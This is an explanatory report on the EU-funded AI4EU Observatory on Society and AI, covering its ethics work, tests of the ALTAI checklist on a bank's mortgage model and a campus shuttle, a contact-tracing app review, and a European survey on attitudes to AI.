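# The AI4EU Observatory on Society and AI: its ethics and law work and its influence on EU policy

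## What was the Observatory, who ran it and what did it publish?

The Observatory on Society and Artificial Intelligence (OSAI) was a research and publishing group inside AI4EU, a project that the European Union funded from 2019 to 2021. It dealt with the ethical, legal, socio-economic and cultural questions that AI raises, which the project called ELSEC questions. Six researchers in Venice and Barcelona ran it. They published articles and directories on the web, coordinated volunteer working groups, organised workshops, tried out European ethics guidelines on real AI systems and surveyed citizens and experts about AI.

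### AI4EU and the European guidelines

AI4EU started on 1 January 2019 under Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme at the time. Its main job was to build a European AI-on-demand platform, a website where researchers and companies could find and share AI software, data and expertise. The European Commission announced in *Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that the project had €20 million for three years and 79 partners in 21 countries, led by the French company Thales. By the end of 2021 the platform's catalogue held 89 AI resources, and 41 small firms and other providers had tried the platform, according to *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, the project's own account in CORDIS, the Commission's research database. That report mentions the Observatory in half a sentence, among "other significant results".

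The ethics work in AI4EU leaned on a text from outside the project. The Commission had appointed 52 people from universities, civil society and industry to a High-Level Expert Group on AI (HLEG). On 8 April 2019 this group presented its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI, after more than 500 comments on a draft. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises the seven requirements that an AI system should meet:

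- Human agency and oversight: the system helps people make informed decisions, and humans can supervise it.
- Technical robustness and safety: it is accurate, reliable and secure, with a fallback plan if something goes wrong.
- Privacy and data governance: it protects personal data, and somebody controls the quality of the data and who may use them.
- Transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system, know its limits, and can get an explanation suited to them.
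- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: it avoids unfair bias and is accessible to everyone, regardless of disability.
- Societal and environmental well-being: it benefits people, including future generations, and does not harm the environment.
- Accountability: somebody answers for the outcomes, auditors can examine the system, and people can obtain redress.

None of this is legally binding. The guidelines came with a draft list of questions for checking a system against the requirements, and the HLEG invited organisations to try it from June to December 2019. More than 350 stakeholders did so, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI) for self-assessment* (2020). DataEthics' *New Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* adds that the trial included fifty in-depth interviews with companies. The HLEG revised the list and presented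 it on 17 July 2020 as the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a self-assessment questionnaire for organisations that build or use AI systems. The group's mandate ended the same month.

### Why the project wanted an observatory

Scantamburlo, Steels and colleagues (2019) set out the plan for the Observatory in *Ethical Observatory description of functions, oversight powers, specific agenda*, a deliverable (a report that an EU-funded project must submit to the Commission under its grant). After scandals such as Cambridge Analytica and the fatal crash of an Uber car, governments, universities and companies had produced many guidelines, national strategies and new research centres. Tables of them fill about half of the document's 33 pages. Scantamburlo and colleagues saw this activity as a good sign but feared "isolation and self-referentiality", with each centre's staff talking mostly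 to people like themselves. The Observatory was supposed to connect these efforts and explain them to the European public, especially in countries that got less attention because of their language. Besides ethics and law, it would cover economic and cultural matters, such as how artists depict AI.

A year later, *Progressing Towards Responsible AI* (Scantamburlo, Cortés and Schacht, 2020) offered a more philosophical defence. It borrows from the philosopher of science Larry Laudan the idea that a discipline progresses by getting better at solving problems. Machine learning researchers usually measure this by counting an algorithm's mistakes on new data. The paper argues that this count leaves out too much once algorithms enter ordinary life, because a program that sorts people accurately may still discriminate, expose private data or give no reasons. It says an assessment of progress should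 take these problems into account, and it credits ethics centres, including the Observatory, with pushing the field towards this wider assessment by involving different disciplines, affected parties and the public.

Their evidence for that last step is thin. It consists mainly of a table of 18 centres, picked from the results of a Google search for words such as "AI", "ethics" and "society", and an overview of the checklists and software tools then available, which they call insufficient and scattered. This evidence shows that many people were working on the subject, but not that engineers had begun to assess their systems differently.

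The team summed up its method as "observe, reflect, report". Observing meant following newspapers, online bulletins and scientific literature for AI-related events in Europe. To reflect on those events, the editors would consult outside experts and the working groups. They would then report to the general public in language that was "simple (but not simplistic)". The founders also hoped eventually to have a standing network of "observers" in different countries, who would pick up local stories that never appeared in English. The Observatory's final report does not mention any such observers.

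### The team and the advisory board

The European Centre for Living Technology, which studies complex systems at Ca' Foscari University of Venice, set up the Observatory and had its first website running by June 2019. The editors then were Teresa Scantamburlo, who works between computer science and philosophy, and Luc Steels, an AI researcher who had founded Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris. By the time of the final report, *Ethical Observatory Report* (Cortés and Scantamburlo, 2021), Scantamburlo coordinated the Observatory with Atia Cortés, a computer scientist at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center with a background in AI for healthcare. Steels and Francesca Foffano in Venice supported them, along with Ulises Cortés and Cristian Barrué at the Universitat Politècnica de Catalunya in Barcelona. Foffano had trained in psychology and human-computer interaction.

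AI4EU also had an ethical advisory board, which was separate from the Observatory. The Venice team coordinated its creation, but the board served the whole consortium, and its task was to regularly assess the project's performance on ethical issues. Marcello Pelillo of Ca' Foscari coordinated the board. Its five members were Luiza Spiru (Bucharest), Itziar de Lecuona (University of Barcelona), Viola Schiaffonati (Polytechnic University of Milan), Patrick van der Smagt (Volkswagen) and Mikael Anneroth (Ericsson). The last two worked for companies with AI businesses of their own. The Observatory asked the board for advice on its website. Cortés and Scantamburlo do not report any of the board's assessments.

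### "Oversight powers"

In the founding deliverable, Scantamburlo and colleagues give the Observatory two functions, spreading knowledge about ELSEC questions and creating a community of people interested in them. The editors could choose, review and publish articles, and they could offer comments to the teams building AI4EU's pilot applications. The deliverable gives them no right to inspect a system, demand papers or stop a project, and it requires nobody to act on their comments. Its title includes the words "oversight powers", but the text grants none, and the word "oversight" otherwise appears only in tables summarising other organisations' reports.

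The team came closest to supervision when it ran a questionnaire on the 41 projects that AI4EU had chosen through an open call, but Cortés and Scantamburlo mention no consequence for projects that did badly. The team also repeatedly told the platform's developers how the Observatory's web pages should look, but according to the final report, "our requirements have not always been included or taken into account".

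Descriptions from outside the team suggest a much stronger role, that of a watchdog. The Commission's 2018 announcement said the Observatory would "ensure the respect of human centred AI values". AI4EU wrote on its website that it would ensure that European AI projects "adhere to high ethical, legal, and socio-economical standards". *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the energy sector* (2024) still described the Observatory as "working to assure respect of European values". In their own slides, *The AI4EU Observatory and Working Groups*, Cortés, Foffano and Scantamburlo more modestly and more accurately call it a "clearing-house".

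### The working groups and their independence

The 2019 plan had four working groups, on ethical, legal, socio-economic and cultural issues, with first activities due towards the end of that year. They started about a year late and in a different form. In the meantime, Scantamburlo and Atia Cortés took part in the HLEG's trial of its draft assessment list, which then had 131 questions, and concluded that organisations needed practical tools and procedures to apply it. In *Progressing Towards Responsible AI*, Scantamburlo and colleagues therefore proposed small mixed teams that would work through specific products with companies and collect good practices for others to copy.

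The working groups began on 12 November 2020. According to AI4EU's *The Observatory's Working Groups on Ethical and Legal AI*, sixteen people came to the second meeting and settled on three themes: education, social awareness, and "piloting trustworthy AI". The education group compiled a catalogue of university courses, the social awareness group helped prepare a survey of citizens, and the piloting group examined two AI systems and wrote a questionnaire for experts. These three groups worked for nine months. A fourth group, on culture, consisted of one workshop session in May 2021.

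Eight people from AI4EU and fifteen from outside took part. They were as varied a group as the founders had wanted, and included Evert Stamhuis, a law professor in Rotterdam; Bárbara Urban González, an anthropologist writing a thesis on robots; and Ricardo Vinuesa, an engineer who studies turbulent flow. Risto Uuk came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI.

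Two of the outsiders worked for the Chinese technology company Huawei, where their jobs included EU policy on AI. Angeliki Dedopoulou was a senior manager in its EU public affairs team, and her topics included AI. Ca' Foscari University of Venice's *Working Groups* page shows that she later moved to a similar post at Meta. Xin Chen led Huawei's European activities on standards and policy. His biography lists the AI4EU group among his "industry engagements", next to committees of the trade associations techUK and Digital Europe.

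Members joined as volunteers and as individuals, and neither they nor their employers signed contracts or paid fees, so there is no sign that Huawei bought influence. The final report does not match names to groups, and nothing in it suggests that either person skewed a result. Still, one group wrote a questionnaire asking experts for their views on the AI Act, the regulation that the Commission had proposed in April 2021, and a company selling AI in Europe had an obvious stake in that law. The founding deliverable's criteria for choosing members cover expertise, geography, discipline, gender and age, but not conflicts of interest. Another member, Joris Krijger, worked for de Volksbank, the Dutch bank whose loan system the piloting group examined. The groups' output is best read as the work of a mixed panel with industry members, and it would have been easier to trust if the Observatory had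 published who worked on what and what interests they declared.

### The publication record

In 2019 the editors planned a quarterly online magazine. Each issue would have a "focus" on one event, a section of debates, and reviews and reports, while news and teaching resources could appear at any time. They scheduled eleven issues between June 2019 and December 2021. For the first, they chose the HLEG's guidelines as the focus and had a working paper from Vincent Müller, a professor in Eindhoven. By 2020 the Observatory aimed to publish new content every week. In May 2020 it finished moving its pages from Ca' Foscari's website to the AI4EU platform.

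Cortés and Scantamburlo count 119 items on the platform by October 2021: 56 articles, 26 reports, 19 networks and 18 centres. The articles range from working papers to interviews with companies. Each "report" is a brief summary of a document issued by a government, company or other organisation, and the networks and centres are directory entries.

By topic, the items divide as follows:

| Topic | Items | Share |
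|---|---|---|
| AI and society | 48 | 40% |
| AI and ethics | 46 | 39% |
| AI and law | 13 | 11% |
| AI and culture | 7 | 6% |
| AI and economics | 4 | 3% |
| AI and gender | 1 | 1% |

Society and ethics together account for 94 of the 119 items. The founders had written that legal, socio-economic and cultural issues were "just as important" as ethical ones, but the Observatory's coverage fell well short of that. The "society" label is loose and may include some economic material, since an earlier count in the team's slides, which covers only articles, puts 9 of 55 under a joint socio-economic heading. Law still had little coverage, with 7 articles in the same slides and 13 of the 119 items. That is a small number for a European observatory at a time when the Commission was preparing and proposing the AI Act.

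The Observatory published more than the team's own verdict on its record suggests. The tables in the final report cover the 21 months from February 2020 and show an average of slightly more than one item a week. Without the directory entries, the average is about nine items every ten weeks, including a new article about every eleven days. But the pace was very uneven. Publication dropped "drastically" from early 2021, when AI4EU moved to a new version of its platform, and during that summer only a few people, mainly technical staff, had access to the site.

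Cortés and Scantamburlo state that the Observatory "has not achieved the expected results" in creating content. They blame the limits of the first platform's design, interruptions during the migration, and a shortage of volunteers, with most pieces written only because the team had asked for them. For a series on companies, the team invited seven firms to answer questions about responsible innovation, such as what trustworthy AI meant in their everyday business, but only Clearbox AI, MediaMonks and Huawei replied.

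The migration is a good explanation for the drop in 2021 but a weaker one for the lack of contributors, since a company can answer interview questions by email regardless of the state of the website. A more likely reason is that outside authors had little to gain from writing for a new site with an uncertain readership. The number of readers is unknown. The founding deliverable had suggested measuring success by web analytics and the number of contributing authors, but the final report includes neither.

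The team also wrote academic papers. An annex to the final report lists eleven, two of which were still under review. Several are about the pandemic, including a legal review of Covid-19 contact-tracing apps, and others are about fairness in machine learning and national AI strategies.

### Workshops and the course catalogue

The Observatory organised three workshops, two of them tied closely to the working groups. The first, "Trustworthy AI made in Europe", took place online on 13 November 2020, the day after the groups began. AI4EU's *Lessons Learnt on Trustworthy AI Made in Europe* summarises the talks. Sonja Zillner described how Siemens builds safety arguments for industrial AI, Roberto Zicari presented a protocol for ethical inspection that his team had used on a system for predicting heart disease, and Karine Perset introduced the policy observatory of the OECD, the intergovernmental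 economic organisation. In the closing discussion, participants said that plenty of methods for assessing trustworthy AI already existed, and that the assessments needed to become more transparent and accountable. The final report gives a total attendance of 184, but it also lists 70 people on Zoom and 156 on YouTube, which makes 226, and it does not explain the difference.

In May 2021 the team joined two other EU projects for a workshop near Venice on using AI to open up archives. At the last event, on 2 and 3 September 2021, the working groups presented their results to about 40 people in Venice and a similar number online. It had panels on law, governance beyond Europe and teaching ethics to computer scientists, with a speaker from Harvard's programme for building ethics into computing courses.

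The education group also searched AI and computer science degrees for courses that dealt with at least one of the requirements for trustworthy AI, and by September 2021 its catalogue listed about 100 from 19 European countries. The group put the list in a shared online spreadsheet and passed it to the AI4EU team in charge of education, which was still adding it to the platform two months later. The catalogue was probably the Observatory's most directly usable output for students and lecturers looking for examples. It cannot show how common such teaching was, because the group chose which areas to search and did not count the degree programmes that had no ethics course.

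## How did it test real AI systems against European guidelines and law?

The piloting group did the most detailed assessments, of a Dutch bank's mortgage model and a planned driverless shuttle in Milan. The Observatory's own staff also trained a team inside AI4EU, screened 41 projects from its open call, and reviewed Covid-19 contact-tracing apps with outside lawyers. The mortgage model is the most informative case because the bank was already using it and the group could question people who worked with it.

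### The mortgage model at de Volksbank

De Volksbank is a state-owned bank with 3.2 million customers and, in 2018, €47.8 billion in mortgages. It uses a credit scoring model, a type of system that the AI Act later classed as high-risk. As Barrué, Cortés and colleagues explain in *Applying the ALTAI framework to a credit scoring algorithm for mortgages*, the model estimates how likely an applicant is to default within a certain period after the loan starts. Its inputs include previous arrears, expenses relative to income, and the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. A loan officer sees the result as a red, amber or green light, makes a separate assessment, and decides whether to lend. Officers can approve an application despite a red light or refuse one despite a green one.

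These officers knew little about how the model worked. The bank explained the main principles to them but deliberately hid how each input affected the score, because officers who knew the details might game the system and make its estimates less accurate. That precaution is reasonable, but the bank had no systematic training in how to use the model. Only supervisors heard about it at internal "road-shows", and they could decide how much to pass on. The bank also had no regular way of collecting officers' experiences.

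This matters because the officer's judgment was the main safeguard against a wrong score. An officer who does not know why a light is red has little basis for overruling it. Barrué and colleagues do not report how often the light was overruled, which would have been a good indication of how much control officers really had.

Staff had twice reported bias in the model. Both times the bank left the model unchanged and wrote guidelines for its users, so correcting the bias depended on the same untrained officers. The model governance department did not respond to the reports by searching for other biases. People at the bank agreed that the model should be fair, but they had no shared definition of fairness. The bank measured in detail how well the model separated good borrowers from bad ones, but it had no fairness metric, such as a comparison of error rates between groups of applicants. Without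 one, it was likely to discover a bias only when somebody happened to notice it.

The published findings cover explainability and fairness but omit most of the other requirements, including privacy and robustness. Barrué and colleagues do not say how many people they interviewed, and they mention no interviews with applicants. One of the eight authors was Joris Krijger, whom Ca' Foscari University of Venice lists as an ethics and AI specialist at the bank. His involvement does not seem to have softened the findings, which are fairly critical, but the study was not an independent audit.

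The bank kept working on these problems. According to slides by its data scientist Rik van Lierop, *Explainable AI* (2022), it chose the credit model as one of three test cases for a policy on explainability, to find out what explanation each group needed. Van Lierop does not credit the AI4EU study in the slides, and the bank's Ethics Office had started work in the third quarter of 2020, before the working groups existed. Krijger (2023), in *Operationalising ethics for AI in the financial industry*, described the bank's governance framework and treated AI ethics partly as a problem of organisational design. This fits the fact that the two reports of bias reached the bank but did not prompt a wider search.

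### How usable was ALTAI?

The case also tested ALTAI itself, and the group ran into several difficulties. ALTAI does not specify who in an organisation should answer its questions, and no single person can answer them all where separate teams handle model validation, cybersecurity and development. The group also had to reorder and reword the questions and work out which were relevant to a bank. Most were generic yes-or-no questions, so the interviewer had to elaborate on them to get a meaningful conversation.

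Even then, staff misunderstood important words. They took "risk" to mean credit risk, when the question was about the algorithm's risks to people. They took "discrimination" in its machine learning sense, as the ability to tell good debtors from bad ones, which people who build credit models want to increase.

Barrué and colleagues concluded that ALTAI has limited use as an independent self-assessment but could provide valuable input for interviews. Their direct evidence is weak. One interviewee said the conversation had already deepened awareness of ethical questions, and the researchers believed a questionnaire would have had much less impact. However, nobody at the bank completed ALTAI alone for comparison. Discussing ethics with outside researchers might also have raised awareness regardless of which list they used.

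The misunderstood words are a better reason to have someone who knows the list in the room. An interviewer can notice that somebody is answering the wrong question, while a person filling in the form alone would probably just tick a box. Interviews may still not be the best solution, since a version of ALTAI written for banks might solve the same problem at lower cost.

Later users had mixed experiences. Partners in SHAPES, a project with health technology pilots, called the tool "reliable and easy-to-use", according to *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies*. Their view may still be compatible with the Volksbank study, since a form can feel easy to someone who has misread it. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, which tested the checklist on a hospital tool, came closer to the bank's experience. It found the checklist very useful only with additional good practices, including common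 training for the different experts and questions tailored to the sector. It also warned that developers may struggle to explain in plain language how their tool works.

In practice, self-assessment often involves a group discussion. For *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), eight people applied ALTAI to a driver-assistance system. Two drafted answers, two more helped revise them with ethics in mind, and the other four checked the result from an industrial perspective. Even without outside interviewers, a procedure like this might catch many of the misunderstandings that came up at de Volksbank.

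*E-LENS* (2025) repeats an earlier review's criticism that ALTAI lacks actionable recommendations and does not account for how far an organisation has progressed in AI ethics. In an industry trial, a mixed business and technical team completed the web version for the system described in *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0*. The system scored lower on human oversight and societal well-being than on the other requirements, but the tool produced no recommendations for either.

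*A Comprehensive Survey and Classification of Evaluation Criteria for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes the criticism that ALTAI sets no criterion for a good enough answer and leaves businesses to judge themselves. *Ethical AI Governance* (2024) adds that manual questionnaires usually take a lot of time, and companies may not know enough about the external data in their systems to complete them.

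The requirements behind the ALTAI questionnaire have held up better than the questionnaire itself. In 2026, AIOLIA's *Operational ethics guidelines on use cases related to human behaviour and cognition* found that ethics principles developed in six European use cases generally aligned well with ALTAI. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* keeps the requirements and adds what developers should be able to show for each, such as a way for clinicians to overrule the system or test reports on its reliability. Such evidence would have been useful at de Volksbank, where everybody could agree that fairness mattered without having to measure it.

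Overall, later work supports the group's view that ALTAI needs adapting and explaining. None of these studies seems to have compared interviews with a well-run team assessment, so it is still unclear whether interviews work better.

### The driverless shuttle in Milan

For its second case, the piloting group used more specialised guidelines, a set of 20 recommendations on connected and automated vehicles. A Commission group of 14 experts, mostly academics in philosophy, law and engineering, published them in September 2020. The recommendations cover safety, privacy, fairness, explainability and responsibility.

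The group applied them to a fully automated electric shuttle that engineers at the Politecnico di Milano were planning for the university's La Masa campus. The shuttle would have to navigate among pedestrians, cyclists and people on e-scooters, without the lanes and rules of an ordinary road. The engineers were working on its control logic and on how it would communicate with passengers and people nearby. The project was still at the concept stage, so the group could only advise on a design.

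The six safety recommendations worked best. Battaglini, Chen and colleagues found in *Safety, Privacy, Fairness, Interpretability and Responsibility of Autonomous Driving* that all six applied to the shuttle and together covered the potential safety problems. But the engineers would still have to define "safe" in numbers. To judge how well the shuttle avoided collisions, for example, they would need a comparable situation as a benchmark, and it is hard to say what is comparable to a driverless vehicle on a crowded campus. They might also have to study who used the campus and design signals that people with disabilities could understand.

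The nine recommendations on privacy, fairness and explainability had more serious gaps. None explicitly called for decentralised data gathering, which broadly means not collecting all data in one place. Battaglini and colleagues considered this a basic requirement for autonomous vehicles. They also argued that consent was not enough and proposed an indicator to show when a vehicle was recording. The point about consent is convincing, since a cyclist passing the shuttle has no realistic chance to agree or refuse. The case for decentralisation is less developed, because the report does not explain how it would work on the shuttle or how much it would hinder safety research.

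Their demand for "complete transparency" of the vehicle's decisions is harder to meet. They acknowledged that deep learning performs better at the computer vision a shuttle needs, but considered its results impossible to interpret. So they suggested deriving simpler symbolic models from the trained networks, but did not test this on the shuttle.

The last five recommendations, on responsibility, asked for things that engineers could not deliver alone, because manufacturers, operators, users and regulators share responsibility for a vehicle. Seven of the nine detailed recommendations for manufacturers and deployers also needed policymakers to cooperate. Battaglini and colleagues suggested first making the team aware of the recommendations, then bringing the industry together to agree on what they required and by when. This approach is realistic, but it left the Milan engineers with little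 to do on responsibility in the meantime.

The report's eight authors included Xin Chen of Huawei and Fabio Fossa, a philosopher in the Politecnico's mechanical engineering department. Nothing in the report's call for stricter control of data suggests that industry weakened the advice. The report does not say whether the engineers changed anything as a result.

Fossa continued this work with the Politecnico's engineers. In *Operationalising the Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2022), Fossa, Arrigoni and colleagues proposed starting with a single technical function, such as one automated task, and using flowcharts or checklists to find the recommendations that apply to it. They tried this on personal autonomy, explainability and privacy.

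An engineer cannot settle a design question with a general principle such as autonomy alone. Full automation can give people more freedom, especially those who cannot drive, but a speed control that nobody can override in an emergency takes a decision away from them. Engineers can discuss which consideration should win for a particular function. Fossa and colleagues called their tools preliminary and acknowledged that examining functions separately could miss problems that arise when they interact.

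In a shorter piece, *From Principles to Practice*, Cheli and Fossa described a more direct approach already under way in the department, where philosophers and social scientists work alongside engineers from the design stage.

### Training and screening inside AI4EU

The Observatory had already tried something similar on a small scale with AI4EU's media pilot, between June and September 2020. The pilot was developing a system to translate online video into many languages by manipulating faces and voices. Its four participants came from the technology company InterDigital, the University of Lorraine and the Norwegian research centre Simula. According to Cortés and Scantamburlo, the participants wanted to understand the ethics of using biometric data and what risks to expect later.

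The training consisted of a seminar on 31 August and a practical session on 10 September. Before the second session, participants picked the requirements most relevant to their work. All of them put privacy first, and they also mentioned transparency, accountability, robustness and diversity. Nobody seems to have chosen societal well-being, although the risks the Observatory later listed were largely social: fake news, telephone fraud with imitated voices, and people losing the ability to tell real recordings from manipulated ones. Developers may well prioritise the duties they can handle in their own code and data, which is a good reason to discuss the rest with outsiders.

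One concern the participants raised was that a tool made for film production might later reach a mass audience, where its effects would be hard to predict. The Observatory recommended documenting the design process and gave them nine tools to use afterwards, including the newly published ALTAI. The participants reportedly found the training valuable, but there is no record of a change to the system.

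Such detailed sessions would have taken a lot of time for the 41 projects from the open call, so the team used a much shorter questionnaire, *An abbreviated assessment list* (Dignum, Nieves and colleagues, 2021), developed at Umeå University for AI4EU. It condenses ALTAI into 15 questions. Respondents choose between set answers worth two points for a criterion they have properly addressed, one for partial work and zero for none. These answers improve on ALTAI's plain yes or no because they state what earns each score.

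The price is that the list covers some of the seven requirements very thinly:

| Requirement | What Umeå's questions ask about |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights, help for users, ease of removal, alternatives without AI |
| Technical robustness and safety | Security, ease of removal, open-source code |
| Privacy and data governance | Data protection, data management, ownership |
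| Transparency | Users' right to information, open data governance, relevant law and policy, design process |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Fundamental rights, accessibility |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Help for users, alternatives without AI, design process |
| Accountability | Relevant law and policy, right to contest decisions |

None of the questions cover how accurate the system is, or whether it makes more mistakes about some groups than others. Non-discrimination appears only in a question that also covers safety, health and freedom of association. A model like de Volksbank's could therefore score well without anyone measuring its fairness. Open-source code earns points for robustness, although publishing code does not make a system reliable.

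Scores are also hard to compare. According to the introduction, a project scores zero on a criterion whether it ignored the criterion or considered it irrelevant, but the questions themselves have a separate "not applicable" answer. Dignum and colleagues said that their list reflected an organisation's understanding and concern, did not fully measure the system's quality, and was not evidence of legal compliance.

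Cortés and Scantamburlo say the team evaluated all 41 projects, but they give no scores or common weaknesses, and there seems to be no other public record of the results. Publishing even the average score per question would have shown where small AI projects needed help. The team also trained the projects' mentors in the requirements for trustworthy AI in September 2021.

### The law on contact-tracing apps

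Dignum and colleagues drew partly on their experience of assessing Covid-19 tracing apps, which probably explains why a general list includes a question about random identifiers that change regularly. The Observatory had looked at the same apps in spring 2020, when governments were deciding which kind to adopt. *Covid-19 and contact tracing apps* (Scantamburlo, Dewitte and colleagues, 2020) combined a technical overview with a legal review.

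Most proposals used Bluetooth. Phones that came close to each other exchanged temporary codes, and users received a warning if one of their contacts later tested positive. In the decentralised design, called DP-3T, an infected person uploaded the codes their own phone had sent, and every other phone calculated its owner's risk. In the rival PEPP-PT design, the infected person uploaded the codes of the phones they had met, and a central server calculated the risk. This design gave the server more information about who had met whom.

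The review started with human rights. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, emergency measures may go only as far as the situation strictly requires. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights allows limits on rights only if they have a basis in law and are necessary and proportionate.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies only to personal data. The review concluded that it very likely covered even the decentralised design, because an attacker might still link the random codes to people, although supporters of Bluetooth apps could argue that the codes identify nobody. Operators would therefore need a lawful basis for using the data. They could collect only what tracing required, use it only for that purpose, and would have to delete it once it was no longer needed to warn people.

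A separate law, the ePrivacy Directive, protects information on a user's phone. An app may read or store such information only with consent, or if strictly necessary for a service the user has requested. The review argued that receiving warnings could count as strictly necessary, but that uploading codes after a positive test needed explicit consent. Installation should be voluntary, and nobody should suffer for refusing.

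On most of these points the review followed the Commission and the European Data Protection Board, including their preference for Bluetooth over location tracking. It was useful mainly as an explanation for non-lawyers. It assessed types of app and did not check any one national app against all the rules. Most of the apps also involved little or no AI.

The review argued that privacy by design is not enough, because an app also needs public trust and must not exclude people. In Flanders, for example, 27% of people aged 65 and over had no smartphone. Its advice on building trust was vague, with calls for inclusive dialogue and "non-violent language".

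Scantamburlo, Cortés and colleagues (2021) were more precise in the journal article *Covid-19 and tracing methodologies*, arguing that the dispute over central servers had been too narrow. They used the idea of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits its setting. Telling a health agency about an infection may be appropriate, but telling the police may not be, however secure the transfer.

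The article also considered how well the apps had worked. Australia's had worked only 25% of the time on some devices, and a test in a tram found the Italian, Swiss and German apps no better than notifying people at random. These results matter for the legal test because it is difficult to call data collection necessary if the app cannot reliably identify who was at risk.

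## What did its surveys of citizens and experts find?

The social awareness group surveyed 4,006 people in eight EU countries in June 2021. About 63% approved of AI and 11% disapproved, although half said they knew little or nothing about it. In October, the piloting group put a questionnaire for AI experts online. Of the 254 respondents, 58% thought that non-binding rules would do little to make AI trustworthy. The citizen survey is much stronger because it used quotas for participants and the team published a full analysis.

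### How the citizen survey worked

The group spent six months writing the questionnaire, which it called PAICE (Perceptions on AI by the Citizens of Europe). An Italian market research company, Marketing Problem Solving, then emailed members of an online panel in France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania, Spain and Sweden. It interviewed about 500 people aged 18 to 75 in each country, with quotas for age, gender and region. The web interviews took 20 minutes on average.

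PAICE has 14 main questions, most answered on a five-point scale. They cover awareness (what people know about AI and where they notice it), attitude (whether they approve of it) and trust (which rules and institutions would reassure them). Respondents first read a short definition of AI as computer systems that can perform tasks that usually require intelligence.

*A Survey on AI and Ethics*, by Barrué, Cortés and colleagues, reported early figures that September. The full analysis followed two years later in a preprint, *Artificial Intelligence across Europe* (2023), and Scantamburlo, Cortés and colleagues (2025) published the final version in *IEEE Transactions on Artificial Intelligence*.

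The sample probably makes Europeans look keener on AI than they were. Panel members are volunteers who are comfortable online, and 40% of the respondents had a university degree, while about 31% of Europeans have any tertiary education. Scantamburlo and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and found that people with more education and better digital skills viewed AI more favourably. Each country also counts equally in the overall figures, so Romania has as much weight as Germany, which has more than four times as many people. Germany and France were among the more sceptical countries, so weighting by population would probably have lowered the approval rate.

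### What people knew

Almost half of the respondents (49.5%) rated their knowledge of AI as basic or almost non-existent, and 20.9% called it advanced or expert. The share with little or no knowledge was 32% among people under 35 and 63% among those aged 55 and over.

These ratings measure confidence as much as knowledge. In the Netherlands, 63% put themselves in the bottom two categories, although the country had one of the EU's highest rates of basic digital skills. One question tested knowledge more directly by asking people to pick out products that might contain AI. About half chose facial recognition, search engines and navigation apps, but a third also chose calculators.

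Far more people had heard of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR (65.6%), than of the trustworthy AI guidelines (28.3%) or the proposed AI Act (29.8%). The GDPR had applied for three years by then, and people constantly saw its consent requests. The AI Act proposal was less than two months old, so 29.8% is surprisingly high. Some people probably said yes because the title sounded plausible. The survey could have checked for this by including an invented law, but it did not.

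Many opinions were also not very firm. Near the start of the survey, 53.4% said AI already had some or a lot of impact on their daily lives. When they were asked again at the end, after only 20 minutes of thinking about AI, 62.2% said so.

### What people approved of

Overall, 63.4% of respondents approved or strongly approved of AI, 10.8% disapproved, and the rest were indifferent. Approval was highest for law enforcement and environmental uses, at about 67% each, and lowest for human resources, where 47.3% approved and 21.2% disapproved. The law enforcement examples included predictive policing and facial recognition in public places, which are among the most disputed uses of AI in Europe. Respondents saw only the name of each sector and a few examples, with no mention of errors or risks.

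In two longer scenarios, respondents imagined using AI themselves. In one, they applied for a job and software scored their CV and answers to decide who got an interview. In the other, a smart meter analysed their energy use at home and recommended ways to save. Respondents were more comfortable with the smart meter (58.3% comfortable, 13.8% uncomfortable) than with the hiring software (44.7% comfortable, 25.9% uncomfortable).

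Both descriptions were favourable. The employer claimed that its software made hiring faster and more objective and used no personal information, which is hard to believe because the system reads CVs. Respondents were not told that such software can discriminate, or whether a rejected applicant could ask a person to review the decision. Fewer would probably have felt comfortable if they had known this. The gap between the scenarios is also hard to attribute to AI, because a smart meter offers savings and advice that people can ignore, while the hiring software can prevent them from getting a job.

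Women approved of AI more often than men (68% against 59%) and were less likely to rate their knowledge as low (43% against 55%). In 2021, a much larger Eurobarometer, the Commission's regular opinion survey, found that men were more positive, with 66% of men and 57% of women expecting AI to have a positive effect. Scantamburlo and colleagues do not explain the difference. The surveys asked different questions, which may account for it, but swapped gender labels in the data would also produce this pattern, so the gender results should be checked before use.

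### Priorities and trust

Respondents also chose and ranked three of the HLEG's seven requirements. Privacy and data protection came top with 30.8%, apparently the share who ranked it first. Security and human supervision also ranked high, but only 5% put societal and environmental impact first or second.

Scantamburlo and colleagues contrast this last figure with the strong support for environmental uses of AI, and suggest that people know little about AI's own environmental impact. They may be right, but respondents were answering a question about priorities "with respect to the previous scenarios", meaning the hiring software and the smart meter. They had just read about anonymised data in both scenarios, and the smart meter scenario presented AI as a way to live more sustainably. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of what people would prioritise for AI in general.

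Universities were the most trusted to ensure that AI serves the public:

| Institution | Trust a lot or somewhat | Trust not so much or not at all |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research centres | 67.0% | 10.3% |
| Tech companies developing AI | 54.6% | 16.0% |
| Consumer associations, unions and civil society | 53.0% | 14.7% |
| European Union | 52.9% | 16.8% |
| National governments | 47.7% | 20.3% |
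| Social media companies | 35.1% | 33.3% |

Respondents trusted the EU about as much as the companies it planned to regulate. Universities may have scored high partly because researchers had designed the survey, if respondents knew this.

People also rated six measures that might increase their trust in AI. In Scantamburlo and colleagues' chart, clear information from AI providers ranks first, with 76.5% calling it important or very important, followed by laws at 76.0% and independent monitoring at 75.3%. They nonetheless present laws as the top priority. Even the least popular measure, diverse design teams and consultation of stakeholders, got 64.4%. Nobody had to choose between the measures or consider what they would cost, so it was easy to support them all.

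People can consistently want laws from national authorities while distrusting national governments, although the paper describes this as a contradiction. They may want a law that will still bind companies whoever is in government.

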